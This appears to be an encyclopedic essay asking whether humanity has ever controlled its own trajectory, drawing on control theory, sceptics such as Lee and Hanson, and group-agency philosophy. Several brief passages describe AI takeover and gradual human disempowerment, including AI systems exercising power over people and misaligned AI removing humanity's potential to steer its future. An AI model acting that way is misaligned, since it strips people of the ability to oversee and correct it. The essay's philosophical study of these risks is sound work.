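# Whether humanity has ever collectively controlled its own trajectory

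## What would it mean for humanity to control its own trajectory?

Whether humanity has ever controlled its own trajectory is a question in the philosophy of technology and in the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers warn that people could lose control of their collective future. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that even incremental progress in AI could permanently end human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Others reply that humanity has no such control to lose. In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), the engineer Edward A. Lee answers that "We never had control" and calls the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything "patently absurd".

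### Trajectory, influence and control

Humanity's trajectory is the broad course of civilization over generations, including its technologies, institutions, population and values. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) uses a longer timescale, defining the trajectory as the path civilization takes through the entire future period in which it could continue to exist. Some of the paths it describes keep civilization roughly as it is, while others pass through catastrophe or a radical change in technology. A trajectory need not be under anyone's control, since a supervolcano could change it as sharply as any law.

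Influencing an outcome means making a causal difference to it, whether or not anyone intended the difference or could have directed it. A commuter who drives to work influences the climate. People also influence the future by what they don't do. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's page about the paper by Baum and colleagues lists a "lack of decisions" among the things that will shape humanity's path.

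*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, revising them when needed. According to the paper, people who write about losing control seldom establish what control is. The paper also requires that the goal not be a foregone conclusion. A person whose goal is for the sun to rise tomorrow controls nothing by achieving it, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. Luck does not count either, since nobody can win the lottery reliably without cheating. What is attainable also changes over time. A voyage to the moon was out of reach for nearly all of history but had become plausible by the middle of the twentieth century.

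Chin and colleagues use "entity" for whoever sets a goal and "system" for whatever the entity uses to reach it. An entity may be one person, a company or a loose community, and it may be part of its own system. For example, the United States government set the goal of putting a man on the moon and was also part of the system that worked towards it, along with contractors and a workforce of up to 400,000.

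On this account, an entity needs four things to be in control. It must be able to set goals, and to replace them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing. Its system must run a control loop, in which it senses the state of the world, decides what to do, acts, and senses again to find out what the action changed. The system also needs enough capacity to cope with disturbances, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Finally, the parts of the system must pursue sub-goals that serve the main goal. A delivery company can let drivers decide how to take each corner, but it has to arrange pay and rules so that drivers who look after their own interests also deliver the parcels on time.

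This permissive account of control narrows the disagreement with the sceptics. Lee allows that people can nudge the development of technology through incentives and penalties, and says that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, a crew that nudges a supertanker into its chosen port has controlled the ship. Watson and Brezovec, two systems theorists, hold that outsiders can perturb a political system but never command it. Chin and colleagues similarly reply that shaping conditions and watching the response is already much of what control consists of. The remaining dispute is over whether nudges reliably produce the result someone chose, and whether it was humanity that chose it.

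### Humanity as the one in control

Humanity as a whole fits the four requirements awkwardly. Chin and colleagues concede that nobody is formally in charge of it, that its aims are not spelled out anywhere, and that no one set out to build it a control loop. They write that its goals emerge from interactions among billions of individuals and countless institutions, through culture, markets and competition among ideas. Yet they hold that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" throughout history, both in setting its goals and in achieving them.

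They can hold both views because they do not require an entity to announce its goals. An observer can infer from what mathematicians do that mathematics, as a field, aims to discover mathematical truths, even though nobody assigned it that aim. They also treat the spread of religions as large populations slowly setting goals. On the account they follow, Christianity flourished in third-century Rome because Christians nursed plague victims whom pagans left for dead, and the population saw that Christian ideals served it better. Their recent examples are the United Nations' Millennium and Sustainable Development Goals and the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty. Their example of a complete loop is the ozone layer. People detected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were thinning it, collectively decided to ban them, and did so, and the layer gradually began to recover.

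This evidence is weaker than the claim requires. If an observer can infer humanity's goals from its behaviour, then whatever humanity ends up doing can count as what it intended, and humanity would always count as being in control. Rome's Christians were one community in one empire. A religion may also spread simply because more of its followers survive a plague, without anyone having compared two sets of goals and chosen the better one. The development goals and the Kyoto Protocol are examples of governments setting goals together, which is only half of control by the paper's own definition. The ozone case has all the parts, but it concerns a single environmental problem. Inferring a goal from behaviour also does not settle whether eight billion people can be a group agent, meaning a group that forms its own goals and beliefs and acts on them.

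### Four claims of rising strength

People in this dispute often defend a weak claim while their opponents attack a strong one. It helps to keep four claims apart:

1. Human actions influence the future.
2. Many people and states control parts of it.
3. Humanity has controlled single global issues, such as the ozone layer. This is issue-level control.
4. Humanity has controlled the overall direction of civilization. This is general control.

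World population shows the difference between influencing a trajectory and controlling it. People undoubtedly influence population. The total reached nearly 8.2 billion by mid-2024, according to UN Geneva's *Growing or shrinking?* (2024). Women now have 2.3 live births on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. But hardly any of the parents behind those figures can have had a world total in mind.

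Many of them did have a number in mind for their own family, though, and partial control begins there. A couple with access to contraception can decide on two children, change the plan later, and get roughly what they decided. Governments attempt something similar for whole countries when they subsidise births, restrict them or pay for family planning. IISD reports that one person in four already lives in a country whose population has peaked. A peak is evidence of control only if the government wanted it and helped bring it about. If the government wanted more young workers, the peak is a disturbance its policies failed to counteract.

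There is a respectable case that humanity has controlled the size of its population, at least in part. The United Nations has had a population commission since 1946 and has published global estimates and projections since 1951, so it has long monitored the total. The goals of the 1994 International Conference on Population and Development included slower population growth. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the probability that world population will peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. It projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then a slow decline to about 10.2 billion, which UN Geneva notes is 700 million lower than projected ten years before.

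A goal and a matching outcome are not enough to show control, however. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) describe the earlier and lower peak as aligning with the goals of 1994, which leaves the cause open. The UN's demographers attribute the change to fertility falling faster than anticipated in some of the most populous countries. People who control a process can usually predict it better than that. Part of the fall might also have happened anyway, because birth rates tend to drop as societies grow richer and fewer children die, a pattern known as the demographic transition. International programmes may still have hastened the decline by spreading contraception, and evidence of the size of that effect would strengthen the case for control.

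A harder test of control is whether humanity could change course. If most people came to believe by 2060 that the world needed more children, no institution could set a new global target and expect parents in Lagos and Seoul to meet it. Population therefore looks like a case where humanity has enormous influence and a good deal of partial control, but weak issue-level control at best.

General control is even further off. If humanity could set its population size at will, it would still control only one part of its trajectory. To control the direction of civilization, it would have to treat population as a sub-goal, weigh it against how much each person consumes, which technologies people build and what kind of life they value, and revise all of these goals in light of the results.

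Chin and colleagues use notation to draw a related distinction. They define a function *f*(*g*, *s*) that returns "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system with a high chance of attaining it. An entity is in control of a goal *g* if it has access to some system *s* for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. It is in control without qualification if every pair of goal and system that it adopts returns "yes". An entity can be in control of one goal but not another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other. Humanity's success with the ozone layer therefore doesn't guarantee success with population, and ten such successes still wouldn't amount to humanity choosing its overall direction.

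Under the unqualified version, however, an entity that set itself two or three modest goals and met them all would count as fully in control. Humanity could therefore qualify without ever trying to steer civilization. In a dispute about humanity's trajectory, general control has to depend on the range of the goals as well as on success in reaching them.

### Degrees of control, and whose control it is

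None of these claims requires perfect control. Chin and colleagues deny that any entity can have absolute control: no goal is certain, control loops break down, no system can meet every disturbance, and anyone who delegates work lets others determine part of the outcome. A shepherd with a dog can move the flock where he wants it without directing each sheep. Control comes in degrees, and an entity can have more of it in one respect than in another. It may reach its goals reliably in calm conditions but fail in a crisis, or hold a course well but change it very slowly. A war or an epidemic therefore does not prove that humanity had no control, nor does one successful treaty prove that it had much. Latent control, an unused capacity to intervene, is harder to place on this scale.

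For Chin and colleagues, the question of whether humans are in control always comes back to who has control and at what level. The Apollo programme put human beings on the moon, but the United States set the goal, and people in India or Brazil had no vote on it. If three or four powerful states agreed on a ceiling for world population and forced every other country to comply, they might keep population under control for a century, but most of humanity would be subject to that control rather than exercising it. Humanity itself controls a global issue only if people across the world, or governments that can fairly answer for them, have some part in setting the goal and some means of changing it. How large a part they need is open to argument, and a treaty that great powers draft and small ones sign is an intermediate case.

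The warnings about AI mostly concern a more basic loss than that of general control. They concern species-level disempowerment, in which humanity as a whole can no longer meaningfully affect what happens to it. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowered humans as unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and argue that people could reach that state step by step, a process they call gradual disempowerment. The philosopher Adam Bales asks what disempowerment would consist of in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). According to Chin and colleagues' summary, he discusses three mechanisms: AI systems might exercise power over people, undermine people's power to acquire desirable things, or take over the key role in determining the future. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses the term situational disempowerment for something much smaller, such as a chatbot user coming away with a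 distorted picture of reality, and contrasts it with the more permanent and structural kind. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) speak of permanent human disempowerment only where people have lost both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term trajectory and every realistic means of regaining it, which could happen to a species that remained numerous and prosperous. Because that definition concerns influence, it does not presuppose that humanity ever had general control. It also does not specify how people share the influence, so it does not settle whether a world in which a few rulers kept all of it would count as disempowered.

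## Why do some people say humanity has no control to lose?

People who say humanity has no control to lose are usually answering a warning that it is about to lose some. Their argument is short:

1. One can lose only what one has had.
2. Humanity has never had control of its trajectory.
3. So humanity cannot lose control of its trajectory.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and Lee ends *Are We Losing Control?* with much the same reasoning. Premise 1 is true of possessions and abilities, since someone who has never had a driving licence cannot lose one. But people also speak of losing things they never held, as when a candidate loses an election, and someone who warns that humanity could "lose the future" may mean it in this second sense.

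The argument rests mainly on premise 2, and whether that premise is true depends on what "control" means. If control means influence, the premise is false. If it means general control, the premise is plausible, but then the conclusion is also only about general control. So even if a sceptic shows that nobody ever steered civilization, people could still have influence to lose.

### Lee's case that technology evolves

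For most of 40 years, Lee believed that the software he designed resulted purely from his own decisions. He now compares this to taking personal credit for groceries he brought home from the supermarket, as if farming, cars and the economy had nothing to do with it. A programmer works with languages, code libraries and search engines that other people built, and Lee thinks these tools affect the result more than all the programmer's deliberate decisions. He calls the opposite view "digital creationism". He thinks engineers supply the mutations in a Darwinian process, and the surrounding culture largely determines which ones survive.

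He illustrates this with a passage by the French philosopher Alain about fishing boats in Brittany. Every builder copies an existing boat. A badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it, and Alain concludes that the sea itself fashions the boats.

Each Breton boat builder wanted a boat that would come home, could see which boats had come home, and copied those. This is a control loop of the kind Chin and colleagues describe, and it worked well for one boat at a time. But no builder chose the design the fleet would have a century later or controlled where all the copying would lead. A design can therefore evolve without a designer, even when the people involved have plenty of control over their own part of it.

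One could argue that humans still select software, because they are the sea it navigates. In the slides for his lecture *Are We In Control?* (2022), Lee grants that users form this sea but adds that technology shapes it. Software filters what people read, and he argues that it also makes them more predictable, which makes its predictions more accurate. Their decisions are then no longer independent of the machines. This weakens the idea that users are in charge, but it doesn't show that they have no control, because everyone's wants have causes and people still sometimes notice a bad habit and change it.

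The slides also narrow the question to whether engineers, programmers, business leaders or users determine the outcome of technology development. That leaves out most of humanity's trajectory, including population and political institutions. Lee makes milder claims elsewhere. In Rorotoko's *The Coevolution* (2020), a summary of his book of that name, he says only that humans are less in control of technology's trajectory than they tend to think. In *The Coevolution of Humans and Machines* (2020), he gives natural selection at least as big a role as top-down design, so design could still account for up to half. In his 2024 chapter, also called *Are We In Control?*, he asks to what extent humans are in control. His evolutionary argument supports these milder claims better than "never".

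### The conceptual and historical versions

The objection has two versions that are easy to confuse. According to the conceptual version, humanity cannot have control because it is a collection of people, like everyone who is left-handed, and not an agent. According to the historical version, humanity could have been in control, but competition, technology and selection determined its course instead.

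Lee's remark about 7.8 billion people belongs to the conceptual version. He asks who "we" are, dismisses humanity in one sentence as an obviously absurd answer, without giving an argument, and moves on to Silicon Valley's engineers, Wall Street's investors and the politicians. Numbers alone can't be the reason, since the governments of India and China each act for more than 1.4 billion people. A defender of the conceptual version has to explain why one billion people can be organized this way but eight billion can't. If the defender says only that nobody has organized all eight billion so far, the claim becomes a historical one.

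The conceptual version claims that humanity cannot exercise issue-level control, so one clear case of such control would refute it. A long record of wars and failed treaties does little to support the claim, because individual people also fail constantly and we still consider them agents.

The physicist Tom Murphy defends the historical version in *The ride of our lives* (2022), an essay on the website Resilience. He compares humanity's path to an amusement-park ride with an "ornamental steering wheel" that gives the children on board an illusion of control. He argues that when a development brings a short-term competitive advantage, the groups that adopt it outcompete those that refuse it, until only adopters are left. Murphy takes from the writer and speaker Daniel Schmachtenberger the idea that superior technology is "obligate", meaning a society must use it or disappear.

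Murphy's earliest example is fire. A tribe with fire could cook food that others couldn't eat, keep warm, flush out game and burn its enemies' land. Farmers later had the advantages of stored food, larger numbers and full-time soldiers. Murphy extends the argument to science, fossil fuels, modern technology, capitalism and democracy. He says people never met to debate whether to have any of these. They did discuss them, but he thinks the discussion made little difference. He compares it to a debate on a raft that is drifting towards a bigger river, where the passengers may decide to go downstream but would have gone there anyway.

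Farming is his best evidence. It emerged independently in different parts of the world and came to dominate once the climate was stable enough, which suggests that no single people's decision caused it. His more recent examples are weaker. He treats fossil fuels, technology, capitalism and democracy as one step, although several countries have industrialized without democracy. He also allows that history could have gone many other ways "in the details". Those details could include much of what people care about, such as whether an industrial society keeps slaves or lets women vote.

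Murphy's argument doesn't explain why the tribes could not all have agreed to refuse. The economist Robin Hanson's answer is that coordination is hard. *Humanity Can’t Steer Its Future Much* discusses his entry in a 2014 essay contest, held by the research organization FQXi, on how humanity should steer the future. He argues that the future is the sum of everyone's actions, but that people have little ability to coordinate those actions, especially over large distances and long periods. There is no world government, and existing organizations rarely plan more than a decade ahead. In *No One Rules The World*, Hanson describes audiences who object that the future he forecasts can't happen because most people wouldn't want it. He thinks they imagine social outcomes as a weighted average of what individuals desire. He says new technology has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it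 enough, whatever everyone else thought.

Hanson goes further and says that today's world is very nearly what it would have been if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it. He offers no evidence for this in the post, and the claim covers only attempts to shape the distant future. A village that drained a marsh to grow more barley got what it wanted and changed the landscape for its descendants, without thinking about the distant future. Hanson could be right that long-range planning achieves little even if people and states had a good deal of control over shorter periods.

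Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the historical version more carefully. He notes that over the last ten thousand years, nobody decided that settled farming would displace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex, or that slavery would become common. He thinks no generation really gets to choose the future as long as there are strong competitive pressures or substantial random drift. This makes the lack of control depend on circumstances that could change. He also allows that some groups, such as the early Christians, have had a fairly lasting influence.

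A sceptic cannot easily hold both the strict conceptual version and the historical version. If humanity is not the kind of thing that could ever decide, then competition never took a decision away from it. Murphy needs the historical version, because he ends by hoping that humanity will acknowledge the danger it is in and develop the agency it has never had.

### Testing the historical version

In the comments on Hanson's contest essay, *Look Hard Then Steer Slightly*, a reader named Marc proposed a test that involves imagining the world rewound to 1900 and the century replayed many times, without asteroids or other unpredictable shocks. The test is whether every run would reach the year 2000 with about six billion people, victorious capitalism, cheap personal computers and petrol cars everywhere, or whether the results would vary widely depending on how humanity or its dominant actors steered.

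Neither result would settle the matter by itself. The runs might differ because an assassin missed or a general fell ill, which would show that individuals have influence but not that anyone has control. If the runs agreed, that could reflect reliable control rather than helplessness, because people may have wanted the same thing each time and got it. For example, parents in every run would want their children to survive, and if vaccines were available, fewer children would probably die in most runs.

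To test the claim, we therefore have to ask whether the outcome would have been different if a large part of humanity had wanted something else and organized to get it. The best evidence against the historical version would be a case where competition favoured one path, people collectively chose another, and the choice held for a long time. Evidence for it would be repeated cases where people agreed on a goal, tried seriously to reach it and were overtaken by rivals who ignored them. Cases where nobody tried to change the outcome are much less informative.

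One of Hanson's own examples counts against the view that humanity has no control. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a 2023 post, he says that the public fifty years ago saw a future of nuclear energy unusually vividly and basically voted no. He says something similar happened more recently with human genetic engineering, and he worries that people will now stop AI, then the next big change, until progress stops altogether. That worry makes sense only if people can sometimes stop a technology that somebody wants. However, some countries kept building reactors, and a public that can reject a technology may still be unable to choose its overall direction.

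*The Choice Transition*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of the sceptics' history. People in the 1870s probably weren't hoping for nuclear weapons and climate change for their great-great-grandchildren. But the essay treats the barriers to steering as matters of degree. People have some understanding of long-term consequences, some preferences about them and some ability to coordinate, and they have used these abilities for grand projects such as eradicating smallpox. This is a good reply to the conceptual version of the sceptics' argument, since small abilities can grow. It is a weaker reply to the historical version, because people can have had some influence over humanity's trajectory without ever having controlled it.

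### Nudging and weak control

Lee and Hanson both think some steering is possible. Lee thinks technology and culture form a feedback loop, so intervening at any point can change the outcome. A law that educates the public might do as much as one that regulates companies. Hanson compares humanity to someone floating down a fast, murky river at night, holding on to a log. That person can't choose the river or reach most places in it, but can look for rocks ahead and swim to one side.

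Hanson's swimmer has weak control, with a complete control loop but little range. If humanity were in the same position, it could reach a few nearby goals but not control its general direction. The swimmer is a single person, though, and Hanson's main complaint about humanity is that it can't act like one, so the analogy assumes the coordination he says is missing.

Lee's position is harder to classify because he uses two different metaphors for steering technology. The first is a car on roads that shift as it drives, so that every turn changes the terrain in unexpected ways. The second, in his closing lines, is a supertanker, which is slow but whose pilot knows which way it will turn. If technology responds like the tanker, nudging it is a weak form of control, but if it responds like the shifting roads, people who nudge it have influence without being able to predict the result.

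Lee's example of privacy law fits the shifting roads better. He says such laws have done little for privacy and have instead given people a flood of small print and pop-ups where they must accept the terms or leave. The lawmakers changed what billions of people see on their screens but, by Lee's account, missed their goal. They could still have gained weak control by noticing the failure and trying something else.

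### What the conclusion leaves out

Even if both premises are true, the argument shows only that humanity cannot lose control of its trajectory. To show that humanity cannot lose influence either, a sceptic would have to claim that it never had any. Neither Lee nor Hanson believes that, and Murphy's competing tribes changed the world enormously. Garfinkel accepts that humanity has never controlled its future but still thinks AI could leave even the most powerful people with unusually little influence over their own lives.

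Garfinkel suggests that humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control through strong coordination, and could miss it. Someone replying to him says more directly that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, could take away humanity's potential to control its future even if humanity has never had actual control. This is the candidate's kind of loss, and the historical version of the claim doesn't rule it out. Even if competition has always shaped humanity's course, people might still learn to restrain it. Only the strictest conceptual version, which holds that humanity could never be the kind of thing that exercises control, would mean that there was no such chance to lose.

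## Can humanity as a whole be an agent?

The conceptual version of the sceptics' argument treats humanity as a mere collection of people, like all left-handed people. A company or a church is also a collection of people, yet we speak of what the company wants or what the church believes. In *Group agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit take such talk literally and argue that group agents exist over and above the individuals who compose them. If they are right, whether humanity is a group agent, or could become one, depends on how it is organized.

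### What a group needs to be an agent

According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit set three necessary and jointly sufficient conditions for agency. An agent must have representational states, such as beliefs about its surroundings, motivational states, such as desires or preferences, and the ability to process the two and act on them. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) gives the example of a simple robot that scans a table top for fallen bottles and stands them upright, adjusting its movements to each bottle's size, shape and position. A sunflower reliably turns towards the sun, but it is not an agent because it copes with hardly any variation in its circumstances.

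This bar is low, and lacking a brain doesn't stop humanity from meeting it. A dairy company meets it because its accounts and sales reports represent its situation, it aims at a profit, and its managers give orders based on both. Humanity has far more information than any company, but it is scattered across millions of places, and people draw opposite conclusions from the same temperature records. We could attribute a belief to humanity if most people hold it. This works fairly well for a single question, but it fails once several questions are connected.

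### The discursive dilemma

*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates the problem with a three-judge court, an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant breach it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
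| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (2–1) |

Each judge's reasoning is valid. Yet if the court adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. Two judges accept each premise, but only Judge 3 accepts both. In general, if a share *a* of the voters accepts one premise and a share *b* accepts the other, the share that accepts both can be as small as *a* + *b* − 1. In the court that is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. If 51 per cent of humanity accepted each of two premises, as few as 2 per cent might accept both.

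The court has four consistent sets of answers. It can affirm the contract, the breach and liability, or it can deny liability and also deny the contract, the breach or both. Each set contradicts the majority on at least one question. If the judges vote on the premises and apply the law to the results, the defendant is liable although two of the three judges think otherwise. If they follow the majority in denying liability, they have to reject a premise that a majority accepts. So a group that must stay consistent needs a procedure that can overrule the majority on some question.

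A group can overrule even a unanimous view among its members. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile if and only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Two of the three accept each premise, but each employee rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. If the group reasons from the premises its majority accepts, it will make the sacrifice anyway.

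Adopting a different voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee consistent collective judgments if it accepts any combination of rational individual views, gives every person the same weight, and settles each question by the same rule, using only people's views on that question. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), they compare this theorem with established results about combining preferences. Requiring large majorities would help a little, because if more than three quarters of voters accept each of two premises, more than half must accept both. But the group would then have no view on anything that divides people more evenly.

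Pettit's remedy is a straw vote. The members vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against their earlier votes. If it conflicts, they identify the votes responsible and discuss which to give up. They can also leave the check to a committee. Either way, the group's views no longer match its members' views on every question, which is why Pettit says a group agent has a mind of its own. If the members won't give up any of the conflicting votes, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

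Humanity has no such procedure, and it can't dissolve either. Suppose a worldwide poll found one majority for phasing out fossil fuels quickly, another for cheaper energy in poor countries, and a third against paying for anything that would achieve both. An agent would have to drop one of the three, but a poll only records them, and each government can keep citing the result it prefers. A group's decisions also have to fit its earlier ones. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. Unlike humanity, a party has officials responsible for keeping track of its earlier commitments.

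Even a good procedure leaves room for manipulation. Judge 1 thinks the defendant isn't liable. If the court votes only on the premises, Judge 1 can secure that verdict by falsely denying that the contract was valid. Governments that negotiate a treaty clause by clause face the same temptation.

### Pettit's five elements, humanity and the United Nations

Pettit requires more than consistency for group agency. He distinguishes five elements: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of members, an authorized voice, a way of constructing that voice, and the capacity for commitment. The United Nations (UN) is the obvious candidate to supply what humanity lacks, since nearly every state belongs to it.

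Pettit illustrates flexibility with a group of people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. No one can or will attempt the rescue alone, so they form a human chain and save the child. They have acted jointly, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A club or company, by contrast, has established procedures for deciding what to do in new situations. Humanity resembles the group on the beach. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, anyone trying to predict humanity's response would have to guess what the governments of the United States, China and a few other countries would do. The UN is more flexible than humanity as a whole because it has standing procedures for taking up problems that its founders had not considered in 1945, such as damage to the ozone layer.

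Members of a group agent must also acquiesce, that is, go along with what the group requires of them and accept that others play their parts. They must acquiesce intentionally, at least in the sense that they foresee what their conduct contributes to, but they need not do so voluntarily. A worker who takes a job only to avoid starvation still helps make up the company. A worldwide group agent could therefore exist without everyone's enthusiasm, and it would not have to be a democracy. But a herder who sells milk and knows of no common purpose isn't acquiescing in one, and most people are in much the same position with respect to humanity. Governments do knowingly acquiesce in the UN when they pay their dues and send delegates.

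The members go along with a voice that settles what the group seeks and thinks. Following Thomas Hobbes, Pettit begins with a single spokesperson whose word the members accept as the group's own. He warns that such a group may not be an agent, because the spokesperson may be only a dictator who gets others to pursue his desires. The same would be true of someone who ruled the whole world. To have a voice of its own, a group has to construct one through a procedure such as the straw vote. The UN has several procedures and several voices. The General Assembly gives each state one vote but can mostly only make recommendations. The Security Council can bind states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, so the UN may have no position on a war in which one of them is fighting.

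The last element is the capacity for commitment. The voice makes up the group's mind rather than just describing it, so a group can't excuse a broken promise by claiming that its spokesperson misread its intentions. The group can also pledge not to change its mind. In an earlier chapter, *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit argues that in practice only a group's dealings with others can establish that it is an agent. The UN easily passes this test because it signed an agreement with the United States in 1947 about its headquarters in New York. Humanity has nobody outside itself to sign an agreement with. It could still make promises to its own members, which Pettit says groups can do, but someone would have to speak for it and others would have to keep those promises.

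By these tests, the UN is probably a group agent, though a weak one. But the agent is an organization of states rather than humanity as a whole, just as a supporters' club can be an agent even if the team's fans as a whole are not. Humanity would act through the UN only if people, or governments that answered to them, accepted the UN's decisions as settling what humanity would do.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a bootstrapping puzzle for Pettit's theory. A set of people is supposed to become a group agent by undertaking to reason together, but it is hard to see how they could do that without already being an agent. In practice, humanity would not need to act as a whole to organize itself, because a few founders can draft a constitution and others can join later, one at a time. The UN grew this way, from 51 member states to 193.

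### Joint commitments and shared plans

Some philosophers locate collective action in the relations between people and require less formal organization. Margaret Gilbert holds that people form a "plural subject" when they jointly commit themselves to an action or a belief. Her standard example is two people walking together. If one turns off without a word, the other has grounds for complaint. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg (2025) explains in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* that the commitment has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, knows that the others know, and so on.

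Eight billion people can't meet that condition. Many are small children, and no announcement has ever reached everyone, let alone left everyone knowing that all the others had heard it. Sandberg suggests that an explicit agreement may be unnecessary. If it were necessary, human civilization presumably could not be a collective subject, because nobody can opt out of it. But if the commitment can be tacit, it is hard to say what people have committed themselves to, since they all take part in civilization but disagree about nearly everything it should do.

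Michael Bratman's *Shared Agency* (2014) explains shared intention in terms of plans. Roughly, people share an intention when each intends that they do something together, their individual plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge among them. Pettit counts the rescuers on the beach as a case of Bratman's shared agency but not of group agency, because they have no way of handling the next emergency.

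Size alone doesn't rule this out. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro has used Bratman's analysis to explain "massively shared agency", in which very large numbers of people act together. But for humanity to act this way, people all over the world would have to at least accept the same plan. Governments come much closer to meeting that condition. Fewer than 200 delegations can sit in one hall, each intending that they phase out a chemical together, and adjust their national plans until these are compatible. That would be the beach rescue on a larger scale, and it could succeed without creating a world agent.

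Governments often promise to act only if others do. The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that a set of such promises is not a single collective decision. A driver may decide to turn left if the car in front turns left. The turn then depends on both drivers, but they haven't decided anything together. Promises that people make openly, in reply to one another, are a harder case for her, but she still regards them as a chain of individual decisions, each of which helps cause what everyone does. Following Carol Rovane, she holds that a group agent requires a commitment to reach a consistent set of beliefs and preferences for the group as a whole. Two governments can exchange promises about carbon emissions for years without making that commitment.

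### Ord and Sandberg on humanity as an agent

In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) compares humanity to an adolescent, because it is about 200,000 years into the million or so that a typical species survives and is growing rapidly in strength but still careless about risks. In a passage from *The Precipice* that Sandberg quotes, Ord treats humanity as a group agent "comprising all of us over all time" and proposes to study its virtues and vices. He leaves open whether these matter morally in themselves or are just useful for diagnosing weaknesses.

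Ord concedes that humanity "is not a coherent agent", since people disagree deeply and constantly compete. He replies that this is true of all collective agents, and that we still speak of a company's interests or a country's priorities. But a company has a board that can settle disagreements, at least enough for the company to act, and humanity has no equivalent. And if humanity includes everyone over all time, most of its members are dead or unborn and can't accept a decision.

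None of this defeats Ord's purpose of asking what people could accomplish by acting together and what responsibilities they share. We can ask what would be good for humanity without supposing that it makes decisions, just as we can ask what would be good for a forest. The comparison with an adolescent is more misleading about control, because an adolescent already has the single mind that humanity would have to build.

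Sandberg goes further and argues that humanity shows collective agency. He defines a civilization as a lasting social structure whose parts coordinate closely, even over great distances and long periods. He rejects the view that general laws fix humanity's course whatever its members intend. His best example is environmental policy. Scientists noticed certain risks, activists and intellectuals made them public, national and international organizations deliberated, and laws and treaties followed. This sequence runs from observation to action, much like Chin and colleagues' control loop.

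Yet Sandberg questions whether humanity is currently capable of autonomy. An autonomous agent, in his sense, controls its actions through rational reflection and self-determined choices. Humanity's institutions make reflection possible, but they don't have enough control over what people collectively do, because the world is still a "semi-anarchic" system of states. Treaties and international courts do sometimes achieve global change, and he takes them as signs that humanity could become autonomous later. He adds that Nick Bostrom's singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, would have collective agency but might use it badly.

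His argument that humanity is already an agent is partly circular. He infers that a civilization may well be a moral agent because its members can coordinate on a large scale, but his definition of a civilization already includes coordination. He also admits that people could dispute whether humanity coordinates enough to qualify. The environmental example shows only that people respond to particular problems, not that humanity acts on a consistent set of goals.

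The case that humanity could become an agent in the future is stronger. List and Pettit's conditions for group agency set no upper limit on membership, and Pettit counts states as group agents, so their theory does not support the claim that a group agent of eight billion people is conceptually impossible.

### What an unorganized humanity can do, and what it owes

Collins calls a group "non-agentive" if it consists of agents but is not one itself. She counts humanity as such a group and argues that non-agentive groups can have abilities. On her definition, a non-agentive group can produce an outcome if each member can behave in a way that forms part of a group-wide pattern, and that pattern would robustly secure the outcome. Buyers and sellers can standardize the price of milk, although none of them could do it alone and many never think about it. Humanity can make the planet uninhabitable,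 and Collins thinks it can probably also alleviate global warming.

Collins thinks that an ability of humanity as a whole explains an outcome such as wrecking the planet better than a long list of what each person can do. She argues that such outcomes depend on how people's actions fit together, and that the group's ability survives changes in its members' abilities. If one person can no longer afford to fly but another becomes able to cut down trees, humanity can still wreck the planet.

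The word "robustly" excludes flukes. Fifty philosophers at a conference might all hit the bull's eye at darts one evening, but at least one would usually miss, so the group isn't able to do it. But a lack of will doesn't remove an ability. Everyone who can touch their nose could do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. Collins thinks nobody would doubt humanity's ability to do this if aliens threatened to destroy the planet unless everyone did so.

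This standard is easy to meet. If two journalists know enough between them to bring down a government, then humanity can bring it down too, because everyone else only has to refrain from interfering. Collins accepts this consequence, which implies that humanity can do whatever any part of it can do, even when the rest would like to stop that part.

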